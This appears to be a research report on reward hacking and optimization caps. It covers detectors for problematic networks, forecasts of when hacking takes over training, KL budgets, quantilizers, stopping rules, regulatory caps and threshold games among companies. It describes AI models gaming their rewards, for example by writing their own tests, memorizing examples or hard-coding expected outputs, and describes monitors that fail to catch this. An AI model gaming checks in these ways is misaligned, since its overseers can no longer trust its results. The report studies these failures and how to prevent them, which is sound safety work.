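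The researchers tested three detectors on five sets of 10 to 23 networks, after one of them labelled each network acceptable or problematic and removed the ambiguous ones. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen problematic network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one set.

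Two detectors that averaged the differences over time scored only 53% and 55% on the networks that could block the highway ramp, although a person watching the simulation would have seen the stopped cars. A third detector, which used the range between the smallest and largest differences, scored 71% on those networks and 88% on the pandemic networks, where the averaging detectors scored 45% and 60%. The gap may arise because averaging hides a few unusual decisions at critical moments. But the range detector did worse on three of the other sets, so a regulator would have to know what kind of failure to expect before choosing a detector.

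These detectors test networks that are already trained. They can't predict whether the next larger network will fail, but they could keep it from reaching users if it does. Pan and colleagues also suggest using a detector during training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the detector would then have to withstand the network's optimization against it.

### Forecasting hacking before training starts

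In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a training run started, when reward hacking would take over. They defined *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers are hacks. Their data came from 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million answers. The runs included two deliberate loopholes, one that let a model write its own tests and another that let it pass by memorizing the examples in the question.

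How often a model hacked before training was a poor predictor of onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset, while others that rarely hacked at first were soon hacking almost all the time. Onset also depended on the training setup, including the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers the model gives to each problem.

The number of answers matters because training can't reinforce a hack until the model produces one. If 1% of answers to a problem are hacks, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. The order of the problems matters because honest solutions compete with hacks for reinforcement. Hacking started earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders, possibly because this left the hard problems, where honest success is rare, until the end. Wu and Tang's finding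 that hacking returned when honest reward was scarce supports this explanation.

Hacking can also spread between problems. Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, hacks it or fails in some other way. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers and updates the probabilities. In simplified form:

> next probabilities ∝ α × current probabilities + β

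Both α and β depend on the answers in the batch. α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, while β can add new ones. Rewarding a hack on one problem can therefore cause hacking on another where the initial rate was zero. One answer that the simulator identified as especially likely to spread hacking hard-coded the correct outputs for three inputs and returned zero for everything else.

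For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, used it to predict the results of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared its predictions with real runs. They also tested a method that needs more compute, which was to train the larger model five times with each recipe and assume later runs would go the same way.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs per recipe |
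|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for errors about early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

If the true median onset is step 100, an 11.3% error means the forecast is off by about 11 steps. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that SimHack put the recipes in exactly the right order. Both methods had no error on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never took over and the scoring rule then records the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

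The last row matters most for safety. It concerns forecasts of the step by which the earliest fifth of runs have reached onset, and a forecast that is too late is penalized four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack was barely better than five real runs on this measure, so a developer who wants to stop before onset should leave a wider margin than the 11.3% figure suggests. Onset is also a late sign of trouble, since nearly half of a model's answers could be hacks before that point.

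SimHack was more useful for choosing between training recipes. Deng and colleagues designed new problem orders by hand, selected four that did well in the simulator and used them for real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders of the same problems. For example, a delay of that size would move onset from step 100 to about step 197. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began. But the loopholes stayed open, so longer training could still end in hacking.

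This approach largely avoids the problem of warnings that come too late to act on, because the forecast is made before optimization begins. It also applies the idea of finding a breaking point on a system with no users. The ten small reference runs took about 133 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. The forecasts also required sampling many answers from the larger model before training, but this was needed only once.

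The main limitation is that SimHack needs reference runs from the same training environment, and those runs must already contain hacking that software has labelled. If nobody has discovered a loophole, there is no record of how its use spreads. The method can therefore predict when a known failure will occur but can't reveal an unknown one. The two models also came from the same family and were tiny by 2026 standards, so the results don't show that the forecasts would work for a leading system.

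### Tracking the correlation between proxy and target

A simpler gauge tracks whether the proxy and the target still move together. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, call theirs the Goodhart Divergence Metric. It is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers:

> GDM = correlation(proxy, true reward) over the latest answers

A correlation near 1 is supposed to mean that the proxy still tracks the target, and a correlation near zero or below that it has stopped. Sahoo and Shenk tested this metric while training an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The proxy score climbed steadily, while the correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 50% to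 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a yes or no. Its answers had grown to fill the length limit, which may have cut off the verdict at the end.

The gauge correctly showed that the proxy was bad, but it didn't warn of a change, because the correlation was poor from the start. The gauge is also noisy, and with this experiment's window of 128 answers, a true correlation of zero will often produce readings anywhere between about −0.17 and 0.17. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once, on one model.

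A high correlation can also be misleading. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a threshold, the correlation is 1 on each side of the threshold. It falls only while the window includes measurements from both sides, after the system has already crossed. Pan and colleagues found in simulations that proxy and true reward usually stayed positively correlated even when reward hacking occurred.

The gauge also requires measuring the target. This was easy for legal questions with known answers, but a feed's operator would have to measure the wellbeing of many users, and could then check directly whether it was falling. The correlation would still give some information about why, and it could show that a proxy is useless before anyone optimizes it heavily.

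Monitoring can fail if the target is replaced with something easier to measure. Sahoo and Shenk also tried a score for how lawyerly an answer looked, which depended almost entirely on length. The proxy rewarded length too, so training pushed the score close to its maximum for nearly every answer, and the score no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

### Watching a deployed system

A regulator who watches only a deployed product will usually learn about a jump after it has happened. The best opportunities for warning come earlier, when a developer can still change the training recipe or withhold an update. Regulators could ask developers for forecasts based on smaller models, along with the reference runs behind them, and for a comparison between each new version and the last trusted one. Either could help identify an update that needs closer testing, though neither would prove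 that an update is safe. Inspecting updates isn't enough, because a system with memory can also change between them, as the models that discovered the hidden Wordle answers did.

After a model is released, it makes more sense to monitor users than to look for slowing down in the model. A platform could measure how long people's sleep or mood takes to return to normal after an unusually heavy week of viewing, and whether that time is growing. This idea is untested, and exams or a major news event could produce the same pattern. A longer recovery time would be a reason to run a proper experiment on wellbeing, much as a possible false alarm in a lake is a reason to take more samples.

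Regulators may have more control over response time than over signal quality. At a growth rate of 0.5 units a month, a one-day response, like OpenAI's restoration of the old GPT-4o, needs a warning distance of less than 0.02 units, compared with 1.5 for a three-month response. Keeping the old version ready and agreeing in advance on what will trigger its return could make even a late signal useful. A fast rollback helps only if someone notices the crossing, the crossing is reversible, and the old version stops the damage.

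A silent alarm is weak evidence of safety. In the example of 100 feeds, where the alarm detects 25% of collapses, a feed with no alarm still has a 4% chance of danger, down from 5%. Better detectors would justify more confidence, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator who fears a severe and irreversible threshold should therefore set the cap as if no warning will come, and use monitoring more often to tighten it than to relax it.

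## How can optimization be capped, and what does a cap cost?

Developers can cap optimization by limiting how far training or search moves a system from its starting behaviour. Regulators usually have to cap something they can observe from outside, such as training compute or session length, but these measures don't closely track optimization pressure. One such developer limit, a rule for stopping training early, kept the target from ever falling in tests, but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The rule also fails if the developer underestimates how wrong the proxy could be.

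### A budget for changing behaviour

The most common inside limit is a *KL budget*, an upper limit on the KL divergence between the trained system and the version it started from. Suppose a language model has 100 equally likely answers to a question. Training it to give only one of them produces a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, while training it to choose evenly among ten produces log 10, or about 2.3.

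For a given budget, the highest average proxy score comes from multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

> new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ)

Lowering λ uses more of the budget. If three equally likely answers score 0, 1 and 2, setting λ to 1 gives them probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%, at a KL divergence of 0.27. Setting λ to 0.5 raises the top answer's probability to 87%, at a KL divergence of 0.66. Always giving the top answer would require a KL divergence of 1.10. A budget of 0.66 keeps a 13% chance of a lower-scoring answer, which helps if the proxy gives its highest score to a bad answer.

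Many developers use a soft cap, subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward instead of setting a hard limit. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes this kind of objective as the norm in modern post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a divergence penalty gets close to the best true reward only if the starting behaviour or the proxy is already good enough. Loosening the penalty gives the system more room to improve but also more room to exploit the proxy's flaws.

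How large should the budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the quality of each possible answer comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question. The developer has M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and a KL budget K. However cleverly the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain over the starting model is at most roughly:

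> gain = σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

If K is smaller than log(pM), the system can't move far enough to use all the information in the data. If log(pM) is smaller, the system has already used that information, and a larger budget only adds a risk of optimizing the proxy's mistakes. The budget should therefore grow in step with log(pM).

| Relevant comparisons (pM) | Largest useful budget | Limit on the gain |
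|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7σ |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 4.8σ |

With ten times as much data, the budget can increase by log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, that means choosing among about ten times as many answers. The limit on the gain rises by only 15% from the first row to the second, and doubling the first row's limit would take a trillion relevant comparisons. The budget increase may be smaller than 2.3, because the method that Aouad and colleagues construct to show that such gains are achievable supports a budget of about log(p√M), which rises by only 1.15 when the data grow tenfold.

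To test the predicted effect of data, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gain each proxy could deliver grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

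The experiment chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and no people supplied the judgements. It also measured the best gain at each amount of data, but did not test a budget that a developer had set in advance.

### Stopping at the edge

Karwowski and colleagues use their geometry, in which training runs straight to an edge and then follows it, to derive a rule for stopping early. The developer first chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy's direction from the target's. Training stops before the first step for which:

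> rise in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × fastest possible rise

The distance is how much the step changes the frequency of each action. The proxy rises fastest per unit of distance when training moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when a step would raise the proxy at less than half that rate. Such a step is more than 60° from the proxy's direction. Because the target's direction can be up to 30° from the proxy's, the step could be more than 90° from the target's direction and so lower the target.

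In the earlier feed example, the target is 2x + y and watch time is 2x + by, where x is the share of videos that match the viewer's interests and y is the share that are accurate. Watch time rises by about 2 per unit of distance until x reaches its limit of 1, then by only 0.1 per unit along the edge x = 1, whether b is 0.1 or −0.1. With θ at 30°, the rule stops training at the edge in both cases. If b is −0.1, stopping keeps the target at 2.475 instead of letting it fall to 2, a gain of 0.475. If b is 0.1, stopping leaves the target at 2.525 when further training would have raised it to 3, a loss of 0.475.

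Now suppose that b is −0.1 and the developer believes the proxy is within 2° of the target, when the true angle is about 29°. The rule then lets training continue as long as watch time rises by more than 0.07 per unit. Watch time rises by 0.1 per unit along the edge, so training follows the edge all the way down, and the target falls to 2, as it would have without a rule.

In Karwowski and colleagues' artificial worlds, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. The average loss ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of world, and was smaller when θ was small. The rule stops every run as soon as any target consistent with θ would start to fall, even though most other possible targets would still be rising. Only about a fifth of the unrestricted runs ended below their peak, so the rule lowered the reward in many runs that didn't need protection. Karwowski and colleagues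 recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

Overestimating the angle θ makes training stop too early, while underestimating it can allow as large a fall as having no stopping rule. A developer could estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of the system's behaviour. For a large model, the developer would also have to approximate how often the model takes each action in each situation, which could be expensive and imprecise.

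### Choosing at random from the best

A *quantilizer* limits optimization when a system chooses an action. Jessica Taylor of the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

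Suppose a person running a feed would be equally likely to pick any of 1,000 settings, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring setting also does 1,000 points of harm that the score leaves out.

| How the system chooses | Average score | Average harm | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any setting, like the person | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| At random from the top 10% | 95 | 10 | 85 |
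| At random from the top 1% | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| The highest score | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Choosing from the top 10% makes each remaining setting ten times as likely as before, so the average harm can be at most ten times the person's. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows which settings are harmful. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds only 4.5 points to the score but raises the limit on average harm tenfold. The best choice in this example is the top 14%, but finding it requires an estimate of the person's average harm.

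The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If people already choose harmful settings fairly often, ten times their average harm could be intolerable. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This can happen because increases in probability multiply across steps. If a harmful plan takes three unusual steps and a 10% quantilizer makes each step ten times likelier, the whole plan becomes 1,000 times likelier. Capping each choice may therefore only weakly limit a system that makes many choices in a row.

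Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, work out how selective a system should be when it knows only the typical size of the proxy's errors. If e is the standard deviation of those errors across the available options, then:

> guaranteed gain in target = gain in proxy score − e × s

Here, s measures how far the selection moves from choosing evenly. It is the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*, which penalizes large increases in an option's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. For a random choice from the top fraction q, s equals √(1/q − 1). Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that e is 0.5.

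| Selection | Gain in proxy score | Guaranteed gain in target |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Single best of 256 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

The guarantee is strongest near the top quarter and useless for the single highest-scoring option, because that option's score could be almost entirely error. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no selection can guarantee a gain, so the right cap is not to optimize at all.

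Bakshi and Bose tested this on simulated robots that search among 256 plans at every step. The search starts from a policy trained to copy demonstrations, and a small neural network trained on preferences scores the plans. One scorer, trained on 300 pairs that a person had compared, predicted 97% of held-out labels correctly. When the robot searched hard for high-scoring plans, it failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, although the copied policy alone opened it in all ten. Another scorer was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true value of the plans the robot was considering, so accuracy on old data is weak evidence of how well a scorer will judge plans unlike those in the data.

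To set the cap, the researchers estimated the scorer's error from 100 pairs of the robot's own plans, ranked by their true value. With this cap, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs on each of two tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, but earned only 86% to 94% of the return that the copied policy earned without any search. The cap therefore made searching safe on these tasks, though slightly worse than not searching. On a simulated hopping robot, capped search scored 539 points and the copied policy scored 502. On a window-opening task, where harder search helped, the cap reduced that benefit.

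The cap also depended on who checked the scorer. In one test, the person who had labelled the training pairs also compared 100 pairs of plans for the check, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. When a second person made the comparisons, the cap allowed hardly any search and the drawer opened every time. Someone who shares the scorer's mistakes can't detect them, so an independent evaluator should do the check. These were simulations with small networks and few runs, and the 100 pairs in the main test had perfect rankings, which a real robot wouldn't have.

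### Goldilocks' law

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed proxy without a cap. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them. They compare this agent with an *uninformed* policy, which knows nothing about the environment or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen safety level, which is no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy.

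They prove that the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward if the agent is to reach the safety level:

> bits needed ≥ D/a

D grows with the gap between the safety level and what an arbitrary reward would achieve. The other quantity, a, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. It matters because any single safe outcome may be impossible, so the proxy has to identify enough of them for the agent to find one it can reach.

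For example, if the safety level is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward achieves about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons, almost eight times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest data set. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far larger, because describing a single outcome in detail could take terabytes.

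The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other outcome's value, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about an almost identical one. It also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but the groups themselves remain independent. People's real preferences have much more structure, and a proxy that captured it could need far less information. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent that asks questions and updates its objective as it works.

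Marklund and colleagues get a different result when they limit the agent. They start it with a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies and penalize KL divergence from that distribution. Their *Goldilocks' law* holds that, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit beats the best uninformed policy when optimized at some positive level of pressure. The only extra condition is that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes differ in practice.

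Intuitively, a little reliable information justifies a small change. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is worth 1 and the other 0, so choosing between them with equal probability has an expected value of 0.5. If a proxy gives the better policy the higher score 60% of the time, choosing the higher-scoring policy with a probability of 55% raises the expected value to 0.51. Unlimited optimization pressure would make the agent always choose the highest-scoring of all possible policies, which might be a rare and terrible mistake.

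The theorem doesn't establish where the right level lies, how much it gains or whether it exists for a developer's own proxy. In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, with scorers trained on 500 comparisons, search lowered the true return on the drawer and plate tasks as soon as it moved away from averaging the plans evenly. For the drawer, even gentle search began to help only at about 1,200 comparisons. With fewer, no cap above zero would have been right, and the remedy was a better proxy. When they devoted half of the 500 comparisons to plans that the robot itself had produced, its return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, though it still failed in two of ten runs.

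### When a KL limit doesn't help

The main objection to KL budgets is that a system can make a rare answer far more common while using very little of the budget. Kwa and colleagues call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, and it can happen when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, so that a few strange answers get extremely high scores.

Suppose a system gives an answer scoring at least t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as it did before training. This adds about 10 points or more to its average score, however large t is. The table shows the divergence this requires if such answers originally had probability e^(−t) (exponentially rare) or 1/t³ (a power law).

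| Extreme score, t | New probability | KL divergence, exponential | KL divergence, power law | Chi-squared divergence, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.0024 | 10,000,000 |

With the exponential tail, gaining the extra 10 points takes about 10 units of KL divergence, however the system does it. With the power law, the divergence needed shrinks towards zero as the answers become rarer and more extreme. The average score looks excellent, but users see the same answers as before 99.99% of the time, so the target has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed KL cap would probably produce a similar result, because once the score is large, more extreme hacks raise it further with less divergence than better answers do.

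One reply is that heavy tails may be rare. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring nonsense found little worth exploiting. A system that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. But they searched only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a stronger search might find more exploitable ones. They also point out that catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may not find them.

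Developers could also rule out enormous scores by capping the reward. The cap can create a new flaw when outcomes really do have very large values. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with limited rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Another option is to limit a different measure of distance, such as the chi-squared divergence. In the table, it rises as the answers get rarer, so a limit on it would stop this kind of hacking. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes a logarithmic version of chi-squared. A fixed limit on these keeps the rise in the proxy finite, even for some tails where a KL limit does not. The proof covers tails heavier than exponential but lighter than a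 power law. A chi-squared limit also works in the table because errors there have a finite variance. If the original probability were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence would fall from 3.2 to 0.3 between the two rows.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with several of these penalties. The higher-order penalties kept the proxy more closely aligned with a stronger reward model than the KL penalty did. However, the researchers had to create the heavy tails artificially, in the main test by raising proxy scores to powers of up to ten. Bakshi and Bose found that KL and chi-squared methods gave similar true returns when the system moved the same distance from its starting behaviour, and that chi-squared helped mainly because the system moved less. For proxies without heavy tails, how far the system moves probably matters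 more than how that distance is measured. Limiting a proxy's rise also doesn't guarantee that the target improves.

### Caps that a regulator can see

A regulator would need access to the system to cap KL divergence, θ or the error on a robot's own plans. Without that access, it would have to cap something else.

| Cap on | How well it tracks optimization pressure | How a company could evade it |
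|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and it misses search after release | Train less and search more, or train on a larger model's outputs |
| Frequency of updates | Poorly, since it limits pace but not size | Make larger updates, or change the system without retraining it |
| Weight given to one metric | Fairly well for that metric, but not for the whole score | Rescale the metric, or add others that rise with it |
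| Session length | Hardly at all, since it limits exposure | Encourage more sessions, or make each minute more compulsive |
| Sudden harm (a circuit breaker) | Not at all, since it reacts to damage | Influence the measure that triggers it, or let harm build slowly |

**Training compute** is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is partly related to optimization pressure, because larger networks and longer training both exposed flaws in Pan and colleagues' proxies. But the total doesn't show what the developer trained the model to do. Two models can use the same amount of compute even if most of it is used to learn text prediction in one and to raise watch time in the other. The total also leaves out search after training. Best-of-n sampling adds pressure with no further training, and the robots that failed to open the drawer failed because they searched too hard while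 running. More efficient training methods would also weaken a compute cap over time.

**Limiting how often a system can be updated** leaves time to measure harm that takes months to appear. But a limit of two updates a year would not by itself stop the invented feed from jumping from an intensity of 2 to 8 in one update. A regulator could also limit the size of each update, but should measure the change from a fixed earlier version. If the limit instead let each update double how often a system gives a certain kind of answer, ten updates could make that answer about 1,000 times as common. The rule would also need to define an update broadly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions overnight without retraining it, and a feed that learns continuously may have no separate updates to count.

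**Limiting a metric's weight** acts on the proxy itself, but the effect can be abrupt. Suppose a feed chooses between video A, with a watch time of 10 and a quality score of 2, and video B, with scores of 6 and 5. It ranks them by w × watch time + (1 − w) × quality, so A wins whenever w is above 3/7 (about 0.43). Reducing the weight from 0.9 to 0.5 changes nothing, but reducing it to 0.4 switches every choice to B. If the company then doubled the watch-time scale, A would win again at any weight above 0.27. A regulator would have to fix the units as well as the weight, and watch for new metrics that reward the same behaviour, such as the share of each video that people finish.

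**A limit on session length** does little to restrain the ranking model but reduces the time it has to do harm. That can be useful when nobody can measure optimization pressure. But the limit also ends sessions people value. With the earlier numbers for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user would, on reflection, want to continue past the sixth video on 26% of visits, even if the videos had no compulsive pull. A limit of six would cut all those visits short. A per-session limit would also give the company a reason to bring users back more often. A daily limit would be harder to evade, though users could still move to another app.

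**Circuit breakers** on stock exchanges pause trading after a sharp fall in prices. A similar rule for a feed could restore an earlier version when a measure of harm passes a set level. This suits reversible harm that appears quickly, and it has almost no effect while the feed works well. The trigger has to track the target rather than watch time, which in Kleinberg and colleagues' example kept rising until the user quit. If the trigger were complaints, the company could make complaining harder. If it were a change since last month, harm could build gradually without setting it off, so a fixed baseline would be safer. Any circuit breaker that waits for damage would act too late if the damage became permanent past some threshold.

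A regulator with the power to demand information could get closer to the real quantity by asking how far each release has moved from a fixed reference version and how many candidates the system compares before it acts. It could also have independent people compare about 100 pairs of the system's recent outputs and check how often the proxy agrees with them. This check would be quick for answers that people can judge on sight, but much slower for a target like wellbeing. The regulator would still need separate limits for different methods of optimization, because the same KL divergence can be safe for one and harmful for another.

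## How does a threshold change what competing companies will do?

A threshold can lead competing companies to hold back voluntarily, but usually only if they all face the same one and know fairly precisely where it is. When harm grows smoothly, each company keeps the whole gain from pushing a little further and bears only part of the harm, so all of them go too far. But if one more step would ruin everyone, self-interest can favour stopping. In experiments, people mostly stopped holding back once they were unsure of the threshold's location by more than a few per cent. Companies that are already at a level they know to be safe may be more likely to hold back.

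### Smooth harm

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2014) tested these incentives on students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. The chips represented cuts in greenhouse gases, but they could equally represent units of restraint by a company, such as making its feed slightly less compulsive.

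A cheap chip cost €0.10 and returned €0.50 to the group, but only €0.05 to the buyer. Each student therefore earned the most by buying none, even though the group earned the most if it bought all 100 cheap chips. On average, groups bought 49.

Companies competing for attention may have even less reason to hold back, because much of the harm falls on the public. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. After one kind of training, the audiences preferred one model's posts to those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Unwanted content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although some increases were tiny and the other model's posts contained less disinformation than before. El and Zou tested the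 models only before and after training, so their results don't show the shape of the curve in between.

### A threshold that everyone knows

In another version of the chip game, every student lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. A student who expected the other nine to buy 15 each had a good reason to do the same, because 15 chips cost €6, returned €0.75 and prevented a loss of €15. But a student who expected the others to buy nothing should also have bought nothing, because one student couldn't reach 150 alone. Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that the threat of catastrophe can enforce the better outcome without any other penalty.

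Talking helps here because people mainly need to know that others will do their part. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding. With a known threshold, 83% proposed exactly 150, and 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

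### How precisely must companies know the threshold?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what 400 students knew about the threshold and the loss.

| Threshold | Loss per student | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
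| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage did no harm because the average loss was still €15, and reaching 150 chips still prevented all of it. Uncertainty about the location spreads that protection over many chips. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, each extra chip within the range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. To its buyer, it is worth:

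> value of one more chip = €15/w + €0.05

The last chips cost €1 each, so buying them makes sense only if w is below about 15.8. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group. Everyone would be better off if the group bought all 200, but each student would rather leave the expensive chips to others.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line with narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

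| Range | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | Four of ten groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | No group avoided the loss |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | No group avoided the loss |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | One group lowered the chance of loss to 93%, and the others didn't lower it at all |

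The percentage that marks the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would have made even the range from 100 to 200 narrow enough. The threat of a worse disaster can therefore sustain cooperation under greater uncertainty, provided the companies themselves would suffer it.

These were single games among students, with ten groups for each version. The results for the known threshold and the widest range are the same in all three papers, so they probably come from one set of sessions and not from independent replications.

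Better information can also help after a game has started. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds towards a threshold that could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, they told some groups that it lay between $108 and $132. If the threshold had been at its average of $120, 70% of these groups would have avoided the loss, compared with 30% of groups told nothing new. With only ten groups of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. Telling other groups a wider range, from $84 to $156, helped little.

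AI companies know even less than most of these players, because nobody knows how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that not knowing the probabilities was especially damaging to cooperation, although groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute a fair share.

### When the present level is already safe

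Diekert is more optimistic about unknown thresholds. In Diekert's model, several users share a reservoir at a level of use that has already proved safe, so they only have to not take more, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students had to pay to reach safety.

A single owner would experiment at most once. With several users, whoever takes more water keeps the immediate gain, while everyone shares the risk of ruining the reservoir. Everyone also shares the benefit of learning that a higher level is safe, which slightly weakens each user's reason to experiment. In Diekert's worked example, the incentive to take more water because others share the risk is stronger.

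Suppose the reservoir holds 100 units, the threshold was at first equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and a total use of 30 has proved safe. Each user's satisfaction grows with the square root of the water they take, and next year's satisfaction counts 80% as much as this year's. Diekert's formulas then give these results for users who coordinate on the more cautious of two equilibria:

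| Number of users | Total use after one experiment | Chance of ruining the reservoir | Safe level at which they would not experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 13% | 38 |
| 2 | 45 | 21% | 43 |
| 5 | 63 | 46% | 53 |
| 10 | 92 | 88% | 64 |

Ten users who already know that 64 is safe will stay there, just as a single owner would. Ten users who know only that 20 is safe will try to take everything, which is certain to ruin the reservoir. People hold back when they have something valuable to lose. Diekert notes that users in the example discount the future unrealistically heavily, and more patient users would take smaller risks.

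The less cautious equilibrium exists at every level, because a user who expects the others to drain the reservoir does best by grabbing as much as possible first. But restraint is fairly robust in this example. For a wide range of safe levels, a user should hold back even if there is a 50% chance that all the others will grab.

This suggests that companies find restraint easiest in a profitable market with a long safe record, and harder in a new market or when a start-up with little to lose enters an established one. If new models keep moving the threshold, companies are more like Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who had no safe level to start from.

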